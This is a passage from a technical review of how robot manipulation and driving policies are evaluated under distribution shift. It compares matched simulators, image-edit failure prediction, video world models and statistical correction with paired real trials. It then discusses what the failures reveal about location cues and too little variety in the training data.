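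Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes and ran each policy 20 times on the robot and 50 times in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 across the scenes and never fell below 0.81. They used only four policies, and with four points, chance gives a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in twenty. Chance is unlikely to explain high correlations in all six scenes, but simulation might still mispredict how a fifth policy of a different design would perform on the robot. On the LIBERO simulation benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well on the real robot and others did badly.

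Before testing a policy in PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues train it for another 1,000 steps on a mix of data that includes about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, so that it can cope with simulated images. Without this step, the correlation with real-world results was too low to rank the policies. The extra training is brief, but it might make a policy more robust to new surroundings than the version a company would install. The simulator would then underestimate the drop in performance.

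Absolute success rates remain hard to predict. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) covers soft toys and rope, which are difficult to simulate. Its simulated success rates generally rose and fell with the real ones during training, but were sometimes higher or lower. Morgan and colleagues found a similar result with Colosseum V2. R² between simulated and real success was only 0.49, although the relative effects of each change were closer, differing by 12.3 points on average.

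### Editing photographs to predict failures

Building a simulator takes effort for every scene, and an engineer may only want to know whether a blue tabletop would be a problem. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, answer such questions without simulating any movement. Their method, RoboART, works like this:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary episodes and ask an image-editing model for one change, such as a new tabletop colour or a person standing close by.
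2. Generate four versions of each edit, and have a vision-language model choose the best one or reject them all.
3. Pass the edited image through the policy and record the policy's internal representation of it.
4. Measure the distance from this representation to those of the most similar ordinary images.
5. Flag the image as unusual if the distance is above a threshold, and predict a success rate equal to the share of images not flagged.

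The engineer sets the threshold as in the thresholded-confidence method from the previous section, but uses distance instead of confidence. If a policy normally fails in 35% of trials, the threshold is set to flag about 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 90 of 100 edited images, the predicted success rate is 10%. Because the distance comes from the policy's own representation, a change that doesn't affect that representation doesn't affect the prediction, even if it is obvious to a person.

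Majumdar and colleagues tested the predictions on two grasping policies that each normally succeeded about 65% of the time. They ran both on a real arm in 12 altered conditions, with at least 20 trials per condition and more than 500 in total. The effects were hard to guess, as changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person standing near the table made little difference.

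The rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points. Some of that error comes from the hardware results, since a success rate measured in 20 trials is typically off by up to about 9 points. This could account for most of the first policy's error. The second policy's error is about twice what chance would produce, although the paper describes it as roughly within the noise too.

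Another reason for caution is that the two predictions used different numbers of comparison images and nearest neighbours, and accuracy for the second policy depended on these numbers. An engineer without hardware results would have no obvious way to choose them.

RoboART also misses changes that don't show in an image. If an object is heavier but looks the same, the predicted success rate doesn't change. The edits don't move shadows when the lighting changes, and an added object can have different shapes in the overhead and wrist images. The method also examines only the first image of an episode, so it can't detect a policy that starts well and fails later.

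The method is still a low-effort way to decide where to collect more data. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst, then trained it further on them. Its success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under other lighting and background colours, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

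### Generating the whole episode as video

A world model is a network trained to predict what the cameras will show after the robot's next movement, so it can continue an episode beyond the first image. The policy receives a generated image and outputs a movement, the world model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. This allows closed-loop evaluation without a robot or a hand-built simulator.

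*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) includes the largest hardware check among these studies. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind trained the company's Veo 2 video model further on robot recordings so that it generates four matching camera views from a sequence of planned arm positions. The team compared the model's results with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. In ordinary conditions, the model ranked the eight versions accurately.

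To test distribution shifts, the team edited the first image of an episode and had the world model generate the rest. They then recreated the edited scenes with real props. The changes were a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy and an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the strongest policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, but these figures cover only a handful of conditions. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones in every condition.

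The videos also helped explain failures. When the instruction named a pink brush, which was not in the policy's training data, the arm went for a familiar banana instead. Robots in the LIBERO-Plus tests made the same kind of mistake. In another generated scene, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it, and the team reproduced this with a real robot and props. This is a good way to find hazards without endangering anyone, but confirming the predicted hazards doesn't show how many the model missed.

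One of the model's known faults is that objects appear from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else. Contact with small objects is especially hard to generate. The episodes last only eight seconds, and people had to score each video by hand.

Some world models overestimate success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested two models, and both made tasks look easier than they were, although it had only five real trials for each task and policy. A baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. The line fitted to that model's results predicts 18% success when the true rate is 10%, but 91% when the true rate is 90%. In *PrimeSim* (2026), another model underestimated the success of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *DreamTrue* and *PrimeSim* measured these errors against a conventional simulator, so their figures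 don't include that simulator's own errors. Because the biases vary this much, a team can't correct a new world model's predictions by adding a fixed number of points.

Some very high correlations come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an r of 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 sessions. Its world model generated video from the movements that each policy had already made on a real robot. The policy never had to respond to a generated image, so errors in the images couldn't affect its movements. The real trials also had to be run first, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict success in a place where the robot has never worked. *OSCAR* (2026) did a similar test with seven policies and found that the correlation depended on how it presented the movements to the model. Drawings of the robot's skeleton worked best.

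A policy can also have the same success rate on the real robot and in generated video but fail in different ways. The real robot might drop a cup, while the robot in the video reaches for the wrong cup, and each counts as one failure. An engineer relying on the video would then try to fix the policy's understanding of instructions when the problem was the robot's grip. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares the types of failure and the conditions in which a policy starts to fail, as well as the success rates.

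Driving researchers are building similar tools. The Gemini Robotics Team cites GAIA-3, from the British company Wayve, as parallel work that uses a world model and edited scenes to test safety. A reliable model of this kind could supply the camera images that the original nuPlan's closed-loop tests lacked.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still be useful if a team measures its bias. Prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements, does this for robots with paired trials. The team sets up the same scene in reality and in simulation, and compares the results. In its simplest form, the estimate is

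estimated success = average simulated score in N extra runs + average of (real score − simulated score) in n paired trials.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 31 times in reality, a gap of 10 percentage points. Subtracting this gap from 70% gives an estimated real success rate of 60%. The real trials alone would give 62%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 75%.

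Whether the simulated runs narrow this interval depends on how often the two results agree in individual pairs. Both columns below have 36 simulated and 31 real successes:

| | Results usually agree | Results unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 31 | 21 |
| Only the simulated run succeeds | 5 | 15 |
| Only the real trial succeeds | 0 | 10 |
| Both fail | 14 | 4 |
| Estimated success | 60% | 60% |
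| Approximate 95% interval | 51% to 69% | 40% to 80% |

In the first column, the interval is about as narrow as one from 120 real trials. In the second, it is wider than if the team had ignored the simulator. The squared standard error of the estimate is

variance of simulated scores / N + variance of (real − simulated) / n.

More simulated runs reduce only the first term. In the first column, even a million runs would shrink the margin of error only from 8.8 points to 8.3. The method is more precise than real trials alone only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores do. If simulated and real scores vary equally, their correlation across pairs must be above 0.5.

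The correlations of 0.9 and above in the previous sections were calculated from the average scores of different policies, so they don't show that a simulator meets this condition. Prediction-powered inference needs a simulator whose results predict which trials of a single policy will succeed. A simulator can rank policies perfectly without doing this, and it would then be no help in estimating any one policy's success rate.

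Badithela and colleagues tested the method, which they call SureSim, on picking up and placing about 120 objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and had a 90% confidence interval. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation between paired scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated runs narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. For a version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth.

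The π0 result came from four starting positions, one of which was hard both in reality and in simulation. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulated runs no longer helped. The simulated runs apparently showed which position was hard, but they did not predict which objects would cause trouble at the easy positions.

To get a higher correlation, they also use the same random seed in both runs and average each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions, because a single simulated run can succeed or fail by luck.

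Another approach, called a control variate, weights the simulator by how well it has predicted the real results, so a useless simulator gets a weight near zero. With the best weight and unlimited simulated runs, the variance falls by the square of the correlation, or about half for a correlation of 0.72. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied this to driving and four-legged robots, and *X4Val* (2026) extends it to cases where the real and simulated results come from different scenes, such as when the real trials used an older version of the software. Badithela and colleagues warn that control-variate intervals can be too narrow when there are few real trials. SureSim uses a betting method to produce more cautious intervals, which remain valid for small samples if the scores have known limits. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses betting more broadly to learn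 about real performance from simulated results.

All of these guarantees hold only if the paired scenes are a random sample from the place of interest and the extra simulated scenes come from the same distribution. SureSim's experiments fall slightly short of the second condition, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection from the 120 real ones. Using paired trials from Boston to correct simulated results for Singapore would be a larger violation, since the simulator's bias may differ between the two cities.

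### Costs and gaps

| Method | Main cost | Needed from the new place | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched simulator | Copying and tuning each scene | Photographs or a short video, and models of the objects | Wrong friction, soft materials, events that nobody modelled |
| Edited images | Small, once the policy is trained | A description of the expected change | Changes in weight or friction, failures later in the episode |
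| World model | Training on a large set of robot videos, and scoring the results | A starting image, which may be edited | Wrong contact physics, invented objects or successes, long tasks |
| Simulated runs with paired real trials | A simulator and dozens of real trials | Real trials in randomly chosen scenes | Rare failures |

Edited images are the obvious place to start because they can show within hours which of many changes deserve attention. A team can then run its real trials on those changes, but it can't put the results directly into the formula for overall success, because the trials were chosen for their difficulty.

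### A simulator with the same blind spots as the policy

A simulator may be wrong in a new place for the same reason as the policy. This is most likely for world models, because they often learn from recordings similar to the policy's training data. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) points out that driving logs contain only the actions that human drivers chose. A policy under test may brake late or drift across a lane, and the world model has few examples of what happens next.

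*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows that a learned simulator can miss nearly all of a robot's falls. Its simulators were trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking, none of which was a fall. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. Such training favours movements that work only because of the simulator's errors, so a policy trained elsewhere might expose fewer of those errors. Even so, when given the true events leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted it in at most 12% of cases.

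One remedy is to train the world model on failures as well as successes. *DreamTrue* trained its model further to follow the robot's actions more closely, and its average error in predicted success fell from 12.9 points to 7.1. Changing the network without adding failures is less promising. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* rebuilt its model with five output heads and the same data. The new version predicted that one policy would fall in every episode, as it did in physics, but another policy trained in the new simulator avoided falling by standing still.

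Physics simulators are less exposed to this problem because their laws of motion don't come from the policy's training data. For example, a simulated gripper can't pass through a cup, whichever kitchen it is in. For driving, though, the behaviour of other road users matters as much as the physics. If a simulator spaced its traffic using gaps between cars measured in Boston, a Boston-trained planner would still face familiar drivers, even on a perfect copy of a Singapore street.

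A second model can check the first, but *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that the checker may miss invented events in the generator's output. Real trials in the new place are a stronger check. Paired trials correct the average bias whatever its cause, even when the simulator and the policy both fail to account for the same thing.

Like any small sample, a few real trials are much worse at catching rare failures than common ones, and if the simulator never produces one either, the estimate will leave such failures out. To find them, a team has to stage them, as the Gemini Robotics Team did with the laptop and scissors, and it can stage only the ones somebody thinks of.

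## What do the failures show about what the systems have learned?

A planner that drives well in Boston and badly in Singapore may have learned behaviour that only works in Boston, learned sensible behaviour from too few kinds of road, or learned everything that can be learned from driving in Boston. The size of the drop in performance doesn't show which of these happened, and each would need a different remedy.

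### Three explanations for the same drop

A system may fail in a new place because it relied on local cues, which accompany the right answer in the training data without determining it. If every pedestrian crossing in the recordings has a yellow sign, a planner can learn to slow down for yellow signs. The failure may instead come from too little variety in the training data. A planner may use the right cues but have trained on too few narrow lanes to steer well in one. Finally, the data may lack the necessary information. Nothing recorded in Boston shows which side of the road people drive on in Singapore, so even a thousand times as much Boston data would not solve the problem.

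Each explanation predicts the result of a different experiment:

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Local cues | The suspected cue, while the right response stays the same | Performance falls even in the home city |
| Too little variety | The number of training cities, with the total amount of data fixed and the test city left out | The drop shrinks |
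| Missing information | The planner receives the missing fact, such as a traffic rule, but no extra driving data | The drop shrinks |

A planner can fail in a new city both because it relied on a local cue and because its training data had too little variety. If all the crossings in the training data have yellow signs, the planner has no way to learn that the colour doesn't matter. Recordings from a city with white signs would fix this, so even if adding variety improves performance, the planner may still have relied on a local cue before.

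### Splitting a drop into parts

An engineer with scored tests from both places can first find where the drop occurs. The earlier example with two kinds of junction split the drop into a change in mix and a change in performance. There is a third part when the new city has situations that never occurred at home. Suppose 20% of city B's junctions have trams, which city A lacks, and the rest are divided equally between signals and roundabouts. The system handles half of the tram junctions correctly.

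| Step | Overall success | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| City A | 97.1% | – |
| City B's mix of signals and roundabouts, city A's performance | 89.5% | 7.6 points |
| The same mix, with performance as measured in city B | 79.5% | 10.0 points |
| Tram junctions included | 73.6% | 5.9 points |

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed a general version of this split. Their version compares performance on a shared distribution that gives most weight to situations common in both places, so nobody has to sort situations into categories by hand.

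Training data from a city with trams might recover some of the 5.9 points. The 10 points are harder to interpret because they come from a kind of junction that was already in the training data. The system may have relied on a cue that city B's roundabouts lack, or traffic there may circulate the other way. The split gives the same 10 points in both cases, so the engineer still needs an experiment to distinguish them.

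### Practising on a map of Singapore

Wang and colleagues tried to replace local driving data with a map. Their method, NOMAD, works in four steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 recorded Boston scenarios.
2. Take 3,200 pieces of Singapore's map and generate eight scenarios on each, with cars placed in lanes and given speeds and destinations.
3. Let copies of the policy drive all the cars, and adjust it by trial and error. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
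4. Penalise the policy for moving away from the Boston policy's choices, so that it keeps driving like a human.

Self-play is training in which copies of one policy interact. The penalty in the last step is 0.08 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones. The whole process takes a billion simulated steps.

They then tested each policy in 800 recorded Singapore scenarios. Success means getting within 2 metres of the destination in nine seconds. Realism, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how closely the simulated cars' speeds, spacing and position on the road match those of human drivers.

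| Policy | Success in Singapore | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.3% to 94.3% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
| Recorded human actions, rounded to the policy's options | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD has a range because the table includes versions saved at different points in training, and those with higher success tend to be slightly less realistic.

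NOMAD raises the Boston policy's success rate in Singapore from 42% to over 90%, which is much more than the policy lost in the move. The policy succeeds in 55.8% of scenarios in Boston, so it loses 13.5 percentage points in Singapore and falls 13.2 points behind the local imitation policy. NOMAD adds 45 to 52 points, so most of its gain must come from correcting weaknesses that imitation policies trained on this little data also have in the city where they were trained.

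To find out whether the map mattered, Wang and colleagues gave the Boston policy self-play practice in Boston and then tested it in Singapore. It did better than before, but its success rate levelled off well below NOMAD's, so general practice does not explain all of NOMAD's gain. However, the Boston practice started from recorded scenes and the Singapore practice from generated ones, which could also explain part of the difference. Practice on generated Boston scenes would isolate the effect of the map.

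The types of failure also suggest that the roads caused much of the difficulty. The Boston policy failed in 57.7% of Singapore scenarios, and in 36.0% it failed after leaving the road. NOMAD reduced these off-road failures to 0.9%, failures involving a collision from 3.9% to 0.7%, and failures in which the car ran out of time from 20.5% to 6.5%. In one example, two cars following the Boston policy drift off a narrow Singapore lane within 2.4 seconds.

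Much of what the policy learned from Boston drivers carried over to Singapore. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch by self-play in Singapore, without any human driving data, it eventually reached 99% success, but its realism score stayed between about 0.65 and 0.70. A policy trained with both self-play and recordings of human driving in Singapore was only modestly better than NOMAD.

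### Does the side of the road explain the drop?

Driving on the left is the most obvious thing a system might not learn from American data. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner called UrbanDriver only on Las Vegas. In other cities, its open-loop score fell by 53.8%, while its closed-loop score fell by 35.1% when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and by 41.5% when they reacted. It did worst in Singapore, which they attributed to left-hand traffic, but they did not test that explanation.

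Wang and colleagues tested whether their own policy did worse in a new city because traffic there kept to the other side of the road. When they flipped Singapore's map so that traffic kept right, the Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. Flipping Boston's map raised the Singapore policy's success rate from 36.7% to 38.2%, still far below its 55.5% at home. The side of the road therefore seems to explain only about an eighth of the Boston policy's loss, and with 800 scenarios even that much could be due to chance.

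Driving on the wrong side of the road causes some serious failures. In one Boston scenario, a car controlled by the Singapore policy drifts into the oncoming lane and hits another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. But the mirror test is decent evidence that such cases are not the main reason for the drop in performance. The realism score fell slightly in both directions, though, so flipping a map may introduce oddities that weaken the test. A planner that works from camera images, without a map, might also have more trouble with left-hand traffic.

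A more basic problem with reading NOMAD as evidence of missing information is that all the policies receive the nearby lanes and road edges as input. The Boston policy already had the layout of each Singapore street when it drove off the side, but it lacked training on such layouts. The results are therefore better evidence of too little variety in training than of missing information.

A better test of missing information would add only the missing fact. LLaDA, a system from Wang and colleagues, comes close by using a language model to read a traffic code and correct plans that break it. They consider this effective for explicit rules but not for the way road geometry affects smooth driving.

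### How far the NOMAD result extends

The policy receives exact positions from the simulator rather than camera images, so NOMAD cannot test the effects of unfamiliar buildings, glare or missed pedestrians. The simulator also moves each car directly by the amount the policy outputs, without modelling tyres or steering.

The measure of success is also lenient. A car only has to reach its destination, and the simulator's settings let it carry on after hitting something or leaving the road, although the penalties in training discourage collisions.

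The phrase "no local driving data" also needs some qualification, because Wang and colleagues took the traffic density from recorded Singapore traffic and used the highest recorded starting speed on each piece of map in place of the speed limit. They point out that a company could get such figures from traffic sensors and road signs. The test scenarios also come from the same Singapore district as the training maps, so the result doesn't show how the policy would drive elsewhere in the city.

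The other cars in these tests usually run the same policy, which could make cooperation too easy. Wang and colleagues checked this by pairing policies from separate training runs, and success barely changed. When the surrounding cars replayed recorded human movements instead, success was lower, but NOMAD still did far better than the original Boston policy.

NOMAD also gives an example of a large measured shift that did little harm. A classifier distinguished the generated practice scenes from the recorded test scenes almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random scene of one kind above a random scene of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Almost all the cars in the generated scenes were moving, and they were typically 124 metres from their nearest neighbour, compared with 27 metres in the recorded scenes. The policy still learned to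 drive on Singapore's roads by practising in this unrealistic traffic.

### Changing season, weather and time of day

If too little variety causes the drop, it helps to know which conditions the training data lack. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) changed the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users, separately and together. The tests used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into camera images from the simulated car's position. Each policy controlled steering and throttle for up to 200 steps, a little under seven seconds.

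On average across the policies, moving from rural to urban roads reduced success by 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and adding rain reduced it by 7%. Changing from rural to urban roads and from day to night together reduced success by only 28.6%, whereas the formula used earlier for pairs of robot changes predicts a reduction of about 52%. In the robot tests, combined changes reduced success by more than the formula predicted.

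Other combinations were much worse. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced success by 81%. Only a policy trained in spring can be tested on that change, and the spring policy that Mallak and Maalouf describe was trained on five recordings. Most of the policies they compare were trained on 14 summer recordings. The 81% and the 28.6% therefore come from different sets of policies, and some of the difference between them may not be due to how the factors interact.

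Results for a single policy avoid this problem. One policy trained on rural summer days, in dry weather and with other cars around, using image features from a pretrained network called BLIP-2:

| Test conditions | Success |
|---|---|
| Rural, day, dry (as in training) | 100% |
| Rural, night, dry | 92.1% |
| Urban, day, dry | 60.6% |
| Urban, night, dry | 84.8% |
| Urban, day, rain | 80.7% |
| Urban, day, rain, with animals | 84.8% |

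The policy did much better on urban roads at night or in the rain than on a dry day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting at night may bring out useful edges in the image. The difference may also arise because VISTA builds its scenes from recorded drives, and the urban daytime recording may contain harder streets than the night and rain recordings. To rule this out, the researchers would need recordings of the same street under each condition.

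### More recordings or more variety

Mallak and Maalouf report that increasing the training data from 5 recordings to 14 raised average success in unfamiliar conditions by 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%. But the 5 recordings came from spring and the 14 from summer, so the season changed as well as the number. With 5 summer recordings, success was 52.4%, so going from 5 to 14 summer recordings added only 4.8 points. A policy trained on a single autumn recording reached 51.5%, more than the policy trained on 5 from spring. The choice of recordings seems to matter at least as much as the number, although each policy was tested on a slightly different set of unfamiliar conditions.

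There is also some evidence that training on variety in one factor helps with changes in another. The BLIP-2 policy's success on urban roads by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1% when rural night recordings were added to its training data, while its success in the original conditions fell from 100% to 98.3%. This comes close to testing the effect of variety, since the added recordings did not come from the test condition. But the tests used about 100 episodes per condition, so the gain could be partly luck.

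Pretrained image features had a much larger effect. With the same 14 driving recordings, average success in unfamiliar conditions was 57.2% for a network trained only on the driving images, and 84.0% to 88.5% with features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2. The network without these features fell below 50% once three factors had changed, while the others stayed above 85%. The features are learned from enormous collections of images, so a policy doesn't have to get all the variety it needs from driving data. The gains were less consistent in the tests between Boston and Singapore, where planners had to do more than follow a road for seven seconds. Speed is also an obstacle, as the BLIP-2 policy takes more than two seconds to make each decision.

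*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes a more direct claim about variety. Jaiswal trained world models on the movements of cars and other road users, without camera images. Each model condenses the first 30 moments of a scenario into a representation and predicts the representation of the next 20. Jaiswal calls the squared error of that prediction "surprise".

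All the models were tested on scenarios from Miami and Austin in the Argoverse 2 dataset. Lower surprise is supposed to mean better generalisation.

| Training data | Scenarios | Training runs | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 3 | 0.273 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 3 | 0.228 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 1 | 0.264 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 3 | 0.236 |

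Surprise was 16.5% lower with the mixed dataset than with the same amount of nuPlan data alone. Jaiswal attributes this to geographic diversity, but the mixed model had also trained on the test cities. Its 63,000 training scenarios were a random sample from a pool of 263,000. Argoverse 2, the source of the test data, supplied 200,000 of that pool, and therefore about 48,000 of the training scenarios. Familiarity with Miami and Austin could explain the whole improvement. The nuPlan data is also labelled as one geography, although it covers several cities on two continents.

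The comparison with 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios would be better evidence, because that model had even more data from the test cities and still did worse than the mixed one, but it rests on one training run that became unstable. Surprise is also a questionable way to compare models, because each model's error is measured in its own representation. A model that gave every scenario the same representation would have zero surprise even though it had learned nothing.

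In the table, the mixed model did no better with 263,000 scenarios than with 63,000, which gives some reason to doubt that more data alone helps. The table can't show whether variety helps in a new city, because no mixed model was tested in one. Testing this would require several training sets of equal size, drawn from one, two, four or eight cities, and a test city outside all of them.

### Do driving models remember places?

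A planner could also do well in the city where it was trained by memorising the streets. It could then predict where the lanes go before its sensors detected them, but it would lose that advantage in a new city. Some reports from 2026 claim that driving models rely more on memorised information than on current sensor input.

*Driving on Memory* (2026), the research behind this claim, mainly audits tests. It uses a model called MemoryDrivoR to examine two popular benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and finds "markedly different demands for interaction". In the first version of NAVSIM, the planner receives one real sensor reading and commits to a four-second path, while the other cars repeat their recorded movements. In Bench2Drive, the planner receives new sensor input after every planning step.

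A planner that knows the road could do well on NAVSIM whenever the other cars don't matter much during those four seconds. If memory alone earns a high score, the benchmark requires little reaction to traffic. That doesn't show that an ordinary planner uses memory, or that it would ignore a pedestrian in front of it. *Driving on Memory* tests for overfitting to location separately.

The NAVSIM results for four cities are also evidence that planners don't rely heavily on memorised streets. If they did, a planner trained locally should clearly outperform one trained elsewhere. But the planner that Naeinian and colleagues trained in Boston scored about as well in Singapore and Pittsburgh as the planners trained in those cities. The Boston planner had more training data, though, which could have made up for not knowing the streets.

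Testing a planner on roads from its training data, but with different traffic, could show whether it has memorised those roads or relies on its cameras. If a truck blocks a lane from the training data, a planner that has memorised the route will still plan to use that lane, while one that relies on its cameras will plan a way around the truck.

### Reaching for the right place and the wrong object

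The best evidence for local cues comes from an experiment with a robot arm. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen on a simulated table and told the robot which one to grasp. The movement is much the same for each object, so the experiment separates the ability to grasp from the ability to choose the right object.

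They recorded three outcomes. Success means that the robot is holding the named object at the end. "Grasped anything" means that it held some object at any point, and "reached" means that the gripper finished within 5 centimetres of the named object. The main policy was SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with 100 episodes for each condition:

| Positions of the objects | Success | Grasped anything | Reached |
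|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairings of object and region | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| New pairings of object and region | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Anywhere on the table, one object only | 15% | 24% | 38% |

The top two rows show results from tests of the local cue. In training, each object appeared in three of the five regions, and in testing it appeared in one of the other two. The training data included every object and every region, but not these combinations.

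In familiar pairings the gripper always reached the named object, so the policy must have used the image to find which of the three regions held it. In new pairings it reached the object only 2% of the time, far less than the roughly 20% expected from choosing one of the five regions at random. Instead, it went to places where apples had been in training and avoided the one where the apple now was. This is very strong evidence that the policy had associated each object's name with certain places.

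Emukpere and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the skill of grasping survives while the choice of object fails. When the pairings changed, the rate of grasping any object also fell, from 57% to 31%. One possible reason is that the arm made a movement suited to an apple when the object was a marker pen.

The wider regions show a loss of skill more clearly. With regions of 12 × 16 centimetres, the gripper finished next to the right object in every episode but was holding it in only 41%. In half of the episodes, the robot never grasped anything. It chose the right object but was not precise enough to pick it up reliably. When objects could be anywhere, the robot grasped something in only 12% of episodes. Even with a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, it succeeded in only 15%.

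These results also count against treating varied training data as a complete remedy. In the hardest condition, where the training data covered the whole table, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 changed SmolVLA's success rate from 2% to 1% and that of the larger π0.5 from 4% to 6%. Short training may partly explain this. The default setting of 30,000 steps with 128 examples each covers 3.8 million examples, while 100,000 demonstrations contain about 5 million moments. If the largest run used that setting, training did not cover all of the data even once.

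### Loss of skill and misdirected skill

A robot that fumbles the right object needs different training from one that cleanly grasps the wrong object. More demonstrations of grasping might fix the first problem. The second robot needs examples that pair the same scene with different instructions, or show the same object in many places, so that it can't succeed without using the instruction.

The earlier robot tests contain several cases of misdirected skill, such as the policy that reached for a banana when asked for a pink brush. Yang and colleagues' policy tends to carry on when the requested object is absent. They call this an achievability prior, meaning that the policy acts as though every instruction can be carried out.

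A similar distinction appears in driving. Wang and colleagues divided their realism score into parts for smooth movement, interaction with other cars and position on the road. As the Boston policy practised on Singapore's map, its position score rose from about 0.55 to over 0.87, but its smooth-movement score fell from 0.51 to 0.42. With practice, the car's position on the road became more realistic, while the policy's control of speed and steering became slightly less human.
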